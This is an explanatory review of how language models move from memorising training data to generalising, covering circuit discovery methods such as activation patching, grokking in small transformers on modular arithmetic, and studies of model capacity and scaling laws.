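# Reusable circuits and the shift from memorisation to generalisation in language model training

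## What do circuit, memorisation, generalisation and overtraining mean?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from examples. In a popular account of how it learns, the model first stores pieces of its training text. With enough further training, it builds circuits, which are small pieces of internal machinery that work out answers, and it can reuse them on text that was not in its training data. Most of the evidence for and against this account comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) suggest more cautiously that the pressures of training may lead models to develop reusable motifs, and that such reuse "could plausibly contribute to generalization". Whether the stronger, two-stage account holds depends a good deal on how its terms are defined, especially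 "enough" training.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through every layer, where two kinds of component add to it. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An MLP block transforms the information at a single position, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Because every component adds its output to a shared stream, a head in layer 2 can directly influence a head in layer 9. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

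A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each component does. Training adjusts them gradually to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. Some developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine one model at many stages of training. Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, comes with 154 checkpoints per model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at every checkpoint of the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

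### How researchers find a circuit

One can draw a transformer as a diagram, with a node for each component and a line wherever one component's output can reach another. A circuit is a small part of that diagram that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification. The usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

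A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other. The circuit works in much the same way. Duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John" and record the first one's position. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. These include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Researchers already knew induction heads from simple copying tasks, but in this circuit they supply a pointer to the first "John".

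To find out whether a head matters, researchers have to intervene on it. The crudest intervention is ablation, which means switching the head off and measuring what the model loses. Setting the head's output to zero is simple but arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's usual output level. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice.

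Activation patching is more precise. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it, the method takes three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original sentence, during which the researcher saves the activity of every component.
2. A corrupt run on a twin sentence that lacks the relevant clue or reverses it. With "Mary gave a drink to" in place of "John gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John".
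3. A patched run, in which one component's activity comes from the other run and everything else proceeds as normal.

Putting corrupt activity into a clean run tests necessity. If the answer breaks, the model needed that component. Putting clean activity into a corrupt run tests sufficiency. If the answer returns, that component was enough to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show why the two tests can disagree. Suppose component C gives the right output only when both A and B do. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the answer back, yet corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone brings the answer back, but corrupting A alone makes A look dispensable because B is still enough. In both directions, patching detects only what differs between the two sentences. A component that handles English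 grammar in general will not show up if both sentences are grammatical English.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the name movers, then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and so on towards the input. They used path patching, a variant of patching that changes the signal along one connection without changing the component's other effects.

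Doing this thoroughly is expensive. With *n* prompts and *k* components, patching takes on the order of *n* × *k* runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts it. The largest model in Li and Subramani's study has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so a thousand prompts would mean more than a million runs. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

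effect of patching ≈ (corrupt activity − clean activity) × gradient of the score

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the component's activity changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every component. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the estimates recover known circuits well, but they matched true patching effects only loosely (R² = 0.27) on the one task where this was checked. Most large studies now use a refinement called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs. Tigges and colleagues scored every connection this way and kept the smallest circuit that retained at least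 80% of the model's performance.

### How far to trust a circuit

Researchers also test whether whole circuits are sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, they disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's score. Disabling the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary, but redundancy can hide its role. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. They added the backups to the circuit, but a deliberate search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

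Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such checks into formal statistical tests. The Mary-and-John circuit failed all three of their strict tests: it did not match the full model's performance, the model still held relevant information without it, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. It nevertheless reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the circuit is real, though its boundaries are imprecise.

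Circuits are also not unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for one copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked different but worked interchangeably, and even repeated searches under identical conditions returned different ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that the choice of corrupted sentence also affects the result, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) documents similar instability when prompts are rephrased. Different circuit diagrams at two checkpoints therefore do not prove that the model has changed its method. Li and Subramani also stress that a circuit that passes the test of necessity for one task can be just as necessary for unrelated ones.

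### Memorisation and generalisation

A model memorises an example when it stores that particular example, so its success there does not carry over to new ones. It generalises when it answers correctly on examples outside its training data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) summarises work by Morris and colleagues, who draw this distinction by separating the information a model holds about one specific dataset from the information it holds about the process that produced the data.

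Training loss does not reveal which of the two has happened. Suppose a model trains on half of all the sums of two numbers below 100. It could store the answers in something like a lookup table, or it could learn to add. The loss measures only how much probability the model gives to the correct answers on the training half, so both solutions can drive it close to zero. The other half of the sums tells them apart. (Some small transformers pass from the first solution to the second long after their training loss has bottomed out, a delay that researchers call grokking.)

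The problem is milder when a model passes over its data only once. Apart from duplicates, each batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on that batch, measured before the weights change, is already a test on unseen text. This is no longer true when the data is repeated. In an experiment in *Requential Coding* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss fell steadily, while a theoretical bound on its loss on new text was best after about one pass and then worsened. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports loss on held-out text because repeated data can produce extreme overfitting.

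A model can memorise its training data and still generalise. Research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) finds that repetition reliably increases the amount of training text that one can extract from a model. Yet in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that took 16 passes over a small set of worked solutions memorised it almost perfectly, and this kind of repetition still beat training on more examples. The repetition may have drawn out abilities the models already had from pretraining, their first and largest stage of training. Only tests on new examples can show whether a model that recites its training set has also learned something general.

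### Three quantities behind "enough training"

How much a model can memorise depends on the information in its dataset relative to its capacity, the most information it can store. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) this ratio is

*f* = *K* / (*C* × *P*)

where *K* is the information in the dataset in bits, *P* the number of parameters and *C* the capacity per parameter. One measures *C* by training on random labels, where there is no rule to find and every correct answer must come from storage; the small transformers in that study held about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate a million parameters can hold 785,000 bits, and 78,500 random yes-or-no labels fill a tenth of the space. Well below *f* = 1 the model has room for everything. Above 1 it cannot store the whole dataset, whatever the length of training. For ordinary text *K* is much harder to pin down, because a good part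 of any text follows from general regularities of the language.

A different ratio, tokens per parameter, describes how developers spend their computing budget. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues settled the trade-off in 2022 with a formula fitted to many training runs:

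loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the model and dataset should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with similar compute because it was trained on four times as much data. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the set-up. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) get about 25.

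A model with 1 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 billion tokens. OLMo-1B, an open model of about that size, was trained on 3 trillion, 150 times as many, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. Twenty tokens per parameter is the best use of a fixed compute budget, but models can keep learning beyond it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-1B, before fine-tuning, kept improving on their benchmarks up to the full 3 trillion tokens. "Overtrained" in their title refers to this kind of extended pretraining.

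Repetition is another matter again. A model that passes 16 times over 100 million tokens trains on 1.6 billion tokens but has only 100 million distinct ones to learn from. Chai and Xiong measured the cost by comparing repeated runs with runs of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of held-out text, follows

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × *z*^1.07, with *z* = (*R* − 1) × *N* / *U*

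where *R* is the number of passes, *U* the number of unique tokens and *N* here counts all parameters. For a model with 80 million parameters and 1.6 billion training tokens, the formula gives:

| Unique tokens | Passes | Training tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter | Extra loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 million | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.01 |
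| 100 million | 16 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

All three runs are "compute-optimal" by the count of 20 tokens per parameter, but their results are very different. Four passes did little harm, which agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues, whose 8.7-billion-parameter model ended only 0.5% worse after four passes than after one pass over four times the data. They found more benefit from heavy repetition, with useful gains up to about 16 passes. The difference is partly due to the baseline, since a sixteenth pass can be better than stopping early but still much less useful than training on new text.

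"Overtraining" has two meanings. In the pretraining literature, it means training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, usually with little repetition. In older machine-learning usage, it means training on a fixed dataset for too long. Fresh text adds information while capacity stays the same, so *f*, the ratio of data to capacity, rises and the model can store a smaller share of what it reads. Repeated text adds no information, so *f* is lower than in an equally long run on fresh text. With 16 passes, the model has about a sixteenth as much data to store and 16 chances to store it. Grokking experiments involve thousands of passes over a small dataset, which is closer to the second meaning, so their results do not necessarily apply to a model like OLMo-1B.

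## How does a small transformer go from memorising answers to computing them?

Researchers at OpenAI found the clearest example of this change partly by accident. They were training small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12. One network had fitted its training examples but failed on new ones, which is normally a reason to stop training. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the person training it went on holiday and forgot to switch it off. The network kept training and, long afterwards, began to get new sums right.

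Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, studied the effect systematically and named it. In their best-known run, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs of numbers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved for 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. This delay grew quickly when the network had less training data. On a permutation task where it trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tasks the network never generalised. It only memorised its training examples for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even when trained on 95%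 of the table.

Accuracy curves don't show what happens inside the network during the long flat stretch. The weights could be drifting at random until they happen to reach a solution, or a solution could be forming gradually without yet affecting accuracy. To tell which, researchers need to know what the solution looks like in the weights.

### A circuit that adds by turning round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed how a small transformer goes from memorising answers to computing them for addition modulo 113. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, or 30%, and every training step used all of them. The network soon fitted these sums, and after around 10,000 steps it could also solve the ones it had not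 trained on.

The method it had learned is not one that a person would choose. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. Adding two angles then adds the two numbers, and a total above 112 wraps round by itself. The network carries this out in three steps:

1. The embedding, each token's initial list of numbers, represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of their angles, 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113. The whole number *k* is a frequency: it sets how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and 113.
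2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply these values and combine them into the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*. They use the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), added up over several values of *k*. When *c* is right, every one of these cosines is at its maximum of 1.

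A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the score of a candidate *c* is

score(*c*) = cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7) + cos(4π(9 − *c*)/7) + cos(6π(9 − *c*)/7)

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
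| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

For *c* = 2, the difference 9 − *c* is 7, which is one full turn, so all three waves peak together. For every wrong answer, the waves take the same three values in some order, and these nearly cancel. One wave alone would also pick out the right answer, but by a narrow margin. With *k* = 1, the candidates 1 and 3 score 0.62, while the right answer scores 1.

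Modulo 113, some wrong answers score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves leaves its total far below the right answer's. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With so few frequencies, the wrong answers don't all tie as they do modulo 7, but the right answer still scores clearly higher than the rest.

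The researchers tested whether the network uses the waves in its weights by removing them from its outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered the test loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most circuits in language models, because the researchers could write the algorithm as a formula and check it on every possible input.

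### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they looked for its beginnings earlier in training, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss on all the sums when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well the wave circuit does alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should hardly affect a network that has memorised its answers, because stored answers do not depend on a few particular waves, but a network that computes its answers with the circuit should do badly.

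| Phase | Passes over the data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | flat | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The middle row rules out random drift. For 8,000 passes, neither the training loss nor the test loss showed any sign of change, yet the network was coming to rely on the wave circuit even for sums it had already memorised. Test performance jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers disappeared. Until then, they probably interfered with the output on new sums. Consistent with this, keeping only the key frequencies raised the network's accuracy during training, so the circuit could already solve new sums before the memorised answers were gone.

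*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the clean-up in an even simpler task. A network received thirty random 1s and 0s and was trained to determine whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were useful only for recognising particular training examples. Most of the weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, and test accuracy rose sharply when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the 27 irrelevant digits.

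*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026), a replication, reports similar results from 30 one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97, 29 of which grokked within 25,000 steps. On average, restricted loss had completed half its fall about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss had completed half its rise about 1,000 steps before that point. The circuit therefore forms first and the clean-up follows, though the phases overlap more than the table suggests.

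The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, for example, can't be calculated until someone has found the five frequencies. This limits how useful the measures are for larger models. Mehendale and Chopra tried a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism, the general waviness of the weights. It rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked.

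### Why the memorised answers go away

A network that has stored all its training answers already has a very low training loss, so it isn't obvious why it should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the fact that training with weight decay minimises two things at once:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

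The size of the weights is their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by raising the right answer's logit, which makes the prediction more confident. That normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit that produces large logits from small weights keeps both the prediction loss and the penalty low, and Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain level of confidence and a generalising circuit needs 20. Before multiplying by α, the penalties are half the squared norms, or 450 and 200, for the same predictions on the training set. Training can therefore keep reducing the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

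Grokking also requires the more efficient circuit to form more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation of just two lookup tables, one that was right on new inputs and one that was confidently wrong on them. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient than the other table, test loss never fell. When both formed at the same speed, test loss fell immediately.

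Varying the amount of training data tests this explanation. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so the norm it needs to produce a given logit should rise with the size of the dataset, while a circuit that adds correctly already handles new examples and should need no increase. To measure the two separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and others on so much data that the wave circuit produced over 95% of the output. The required norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others.

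The two lines must cross at some dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Memorising is more efficient below that size, so training doesn't push the network to switch, while generalising is more efficient above it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar threshold in the share of possible examples that a network must train on.

This led to an untested prediction. If the balance depends on the data, then a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising when training continues on a small enough part of its dataset. Varma and colleagues trained networks to 100% test accuracy on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 of them. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they named ungrokking. In ordinary forgetting, new material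 can overwrite what a network has learned, but here the only change was the removal of examples. The dataset size at which the collapse occurred also stayed the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, α. The theory requires this because α scales the penalty on both circuits equally. Ungrokking also appeared on most of nine further tasks.

The critical size is only approximate. Varma and colleagues also trained new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, close to where the two circuits should be evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs ended at middling test accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking, and others stayed there for millions of passes before generalising fully. Keeping a circuit also seems to take less data than finding it. One new network needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that already had the generalising circuit stayed at about that level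 on 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", since the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

The larger difficulty is that some networks grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run, and the network still grokked. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting), but they trained for 40,000 passes and Power and colleagues for up to a million steps, so training length may explain part of the difference. Mehendale and Chopra's results are harder to reconcile with a leading role for weight decay. In a simple network without attention, trained with a different loss, switching off weight decay barely changed the time of grokking, which stayed at about 12,700 steps. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also describes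 a mathematical model in which generalisation comes late without weight decay.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends slightly towards efficient solutions, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. This conjecture would fit the finding that grokking is slower when weight decay is weak. Where weight decay is present, their case is strong because they correctly predicted a surprising result, ungrokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) extends the idea by treating the delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights from the size of the memorising solution to that of the generalising one. The theory predicts no delay when the generalising solution has the larger weights, and none occurred in 15 runs on such a task.

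### Does compression cause the switch?

One common explanation of grokking is that the network generalises because it compresses a large table of answers into a short rule. Several studies have found that networks become simpler by some measure around the time they grok, but this leaves open whether compression or generalisation comes first. Mehendale and Chopra tested the order directly for one kind of compression, a fall in rank.

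The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A matrix with 128 directions available may rely on only a dozen, and *effective rank* is a smooth version of this count that gives less weight to directions the matrix barely uses. All 29 of the transformers that grokked had fitted their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The timing of the fall in rank had a correlation of 0.99 with the timing of generalisation, and the steepest part of the fall came on average 905 steps after the 95% mark. If the fall had followed from memorising, it would have come at about the same step in every network. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of the matrix feeding the MLP block fell by 60% in these networks, compared with 15–23% in seven that memorised and never generalised.

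Whether compression appears to start before grokking depends on the test accuracy used to date grokking. Rank began to fall when test accuracy was already rising and stood at about a third, on average some 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95%. Someone who dates grokking by the 95% mark could therefore correctly report that compression starts first. This may partly explain the disagreement with *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), which holds that a related kind of simplification, in the network's internal representations, comes before generalisation. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) agrees with Mehendale and Chopra and finds a much longer lag, of about 20,000 steps.

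An intervention is more informative. If low rank makes a network generalise, forcing a matrix to have low rank from the start should bring grokking forward. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing the matrix as a product of two thinner ones, which limits its rank to their shared dimension. Splitting a matrix changes how it trains even without a rank limit, so they compared each limited network with one split the same way but without the limit. For the matrix feeding the MLP block, the unlimited version grokked at step 14,100 on average, and the version limited to 32 directions grokked at step 14,350. Tighter limits of 24 and 16 delayed grokking to about step 16,400 and prevented it in some runs, although the finished solution needs only about 13 directions. Limiting the rank of the embedding was worse, and 15 of 20 runs never grokked.

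In the simpler network without attention, splitting the matrix made grokking seven to eight times faster even with no limit on rank. A researcher who compared a low-rank network only with an ordinary one would have attributed this speedup to compression.

There were only five runs for each setting, with a spread of several thousand steps, so the experiment cannot rule out a small benefit, but it makes it very unlikely that falling rank drives the switch. The fall looks more like another measure of the clean-up phase. The number of directions that the transformer's outputs depend on shrank as excluded loss rose, which is when the memorised answers were being removed. The embedding ended up using about eight directions, as the wave circuit implies, because it has roughly four frequencies and each needs a sine and a cosine.

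These findings do not refute Varma and colleagues' theory, which concerns the size of the weights. A matrix can have small weights and high rank, or large weights and low rank. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of squared weights was already falling throughout circuit formation, thousands of passes before test accuracy improved. So compression in the sense of smaller weights came before generalisation, at least in that network, while compression into fewer directions happened at the same time as generalisation or later.

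### What is special about these tasks

Modular addition has one exact rule that covers every case. A network that finds this rule can reach 100% test accuracy without its stored answers. Most text has no such rule. A model can't compute the date of a battle or the spelling of a surname, so it would get these wrong if it dropped its stored answers.

The datasets are also tiny. Nanda and colleagues' 3,830 training sums each have one of 113 possible answers, so storing all the answers takes about 26,000 bits. Their network has roughly 226,000 parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in other small transformers, and at that rate the answers would fill around 15% of the network's capacity. A network with that much spare capacity can memorise everything first and generalise later, and the outcome depends on model size as well as on data.

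Experimenters choose the amount of data carefully because the delay occurs only within a certain range. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, networks that trained on 30–50% of the sums grokked. With 60% or more they generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 passes. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of its sums because the delay disappears with larger shares. Pearce and colleagues call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that goes away if the model size, weight decay or amount of data is not right. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also produced grokking outside arithmetic, with images, language and molecules, but they had to induce it.

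The most important difference between these small transformers and language models may be that the small ones see the same training examples many times. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new ones at every step from about ten billion possible pairs. Training loss and test loss fell together, without grokking. When they used 700 fixed examples of the same task, test loss fell clearly later than training loss. They saw the same contrast when a transformer had to continue repeated sequences, a task it solves with induction heads. On fresh data, the loss still dropped abruptly as the induction heads formed, but it dropped on training and test examples at the same time. A sudden improvement is therefore not by itself a sign of grokking, because a circuit can appear suddenly in a model that was never memorising.

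The sharpness of the switch also depends on there being only two kinds of solution, one that forms quickly but is inefficient and one that forms slowly but is efficient. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits in between. Predicting text requires many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect the circuits involved to differ widely in how fast they form and how efficient they are. Pearce and colleagues suggest that very large models may grok many things at different speeds, in which case the overall loss might never change suddenly.

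## How do model size and the amount of data decide whether a model memorises or generalises?

Small transformers that grok have far more capacity than they need to store their training answers, whereas large language models train on far more text than they could store. The ratio of data to capacity, *f*, strongly affects whether a model memorises or generalises, but it does not decide the outcome alone. Some models with enough capacity to memorise everything generalise straight away, and some memorise and generalise at the same time.

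### How many bits a model can store

A model that completes a passage from its training data may have stored the passage or may be able to work it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply may give the right answer whether or not it has seen that text.

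They separate the two cases by compression. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, because likely text can have a short code: a passage with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of that kind of text:

memorised bits = code length with the reference model − code length with the better of the two models

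Suppose encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model. The 50 bits saved count as memorised, because they reflect information about the passage that general knowledge doesn't supply. Any other information the trained model holds about the passage counts as generalisation. If encoding takes 150 bits with both models, nothing counts as memorised, even if the trained model can reproduce the passage exactly.

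Morris and colleagues measured how much models can memorise by training them on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. They stored small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 of these sequences.

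The limit rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Weight precision mattered much less. Doubling it from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

### When the data no longer fits

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, after carefully removing duplicates. The loss on new text rose as the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. This pattern is known as double descent. One theory they mention is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

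They also tested whether the models could complete training sequences from the first 32 tokens. The models completed every sequence when the training set was very small, but as it grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for sequences the models had never seen. The remaining completions were therefore due to generalisation.

Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills up. Their curve compares different models, each trained on a dataset of a different size. It doesn't show one model changing its method during training, so their "grokking" is not the delay that Power and colleagues discovered.

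Their figure gives a rough idea of the position of a modern language model. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

29 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiment was 400 times smaller and was storing random tokens. A related result does hold at a larger scale. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts, from capacity and dataset size, how reliably someone can tell whether a passage was in the training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three dataset sizes, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The measured scores were about 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

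Storage can also be very uneven around the average of 0.002 bits per token. At 11 bits each, 29 billion bits would hold 2.6 billion random tokens. Llama-3-8B could therefore store many passages word for word if it stored almost nothing specific about the rest of its training text.

### Why spare capacity is not enough

If capacity alone decided the matter, a network would memorise first whenever its training data fitted. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, by Song and Ye, tests this with small transformers that learn division modulo a prime number *p*. Each network trains on half of the possible pairs. For *p* = 113, the number of parameters needed to store all the answers is:

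113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328 training pairs

6,328 × log₂ 115 ≈ 43,300 bits

43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 parameters

(The vocabulary has 115 symbols, because it includes the division sign and the equals sign.)

Song and Ye varied the number of parameters and found three regimes. The smallest networks failed on both the training and test pairs. Somewhat larger ones learned the training pairs and generalised at the same time. The largest fitted the training pairs first and generalised later, a pattern called grokking.

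The first networks to succeed had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. By this estimate they could not have stored all the answers, so they must have found a more compact solution. More surprisingly, networks with somewhat more than 55,000 parameters also generalised without a delay. They did not memorise the answers first, although they had room to store them all.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes, and they timed each one:

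- The *memorisation time* is the number of passes a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The random dataset contains as many bits as the division problems, but it has no rule to find.
- The *generalisation time* is the number of passes the network needs to reach 99% accuracy on division problems outside its training set.

They measured both times for ten primes between 97 and 139, with ten random starts for each prime and network size. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on *f*:

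passes to memorise ≈ 12.068 × e^(11.109 *f*)

For *p* = 113, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Share of capacity needed (*f*) | Passes to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.5 | 3,100 |
| 138,000 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 184,000 | 0.3 | 340 |
| 276,000 | 0.2 | 110 |
| 552,000 | 0.1 | 37 |

A network with twice the capacity it needs to memorise its training data still takes about 3,100 passes through the data to do so. A network five times larger takes about 37, which is some 85 times faster. The same increase in size makes generalisation only about six times faster, according to Song and Ye's fitted law. Small networks therefore learn the rule before they memorise the answers, and large networks memorise first.

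Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking requires the generalising circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one, which seems to happen only when the network has plenty of spare capacity.

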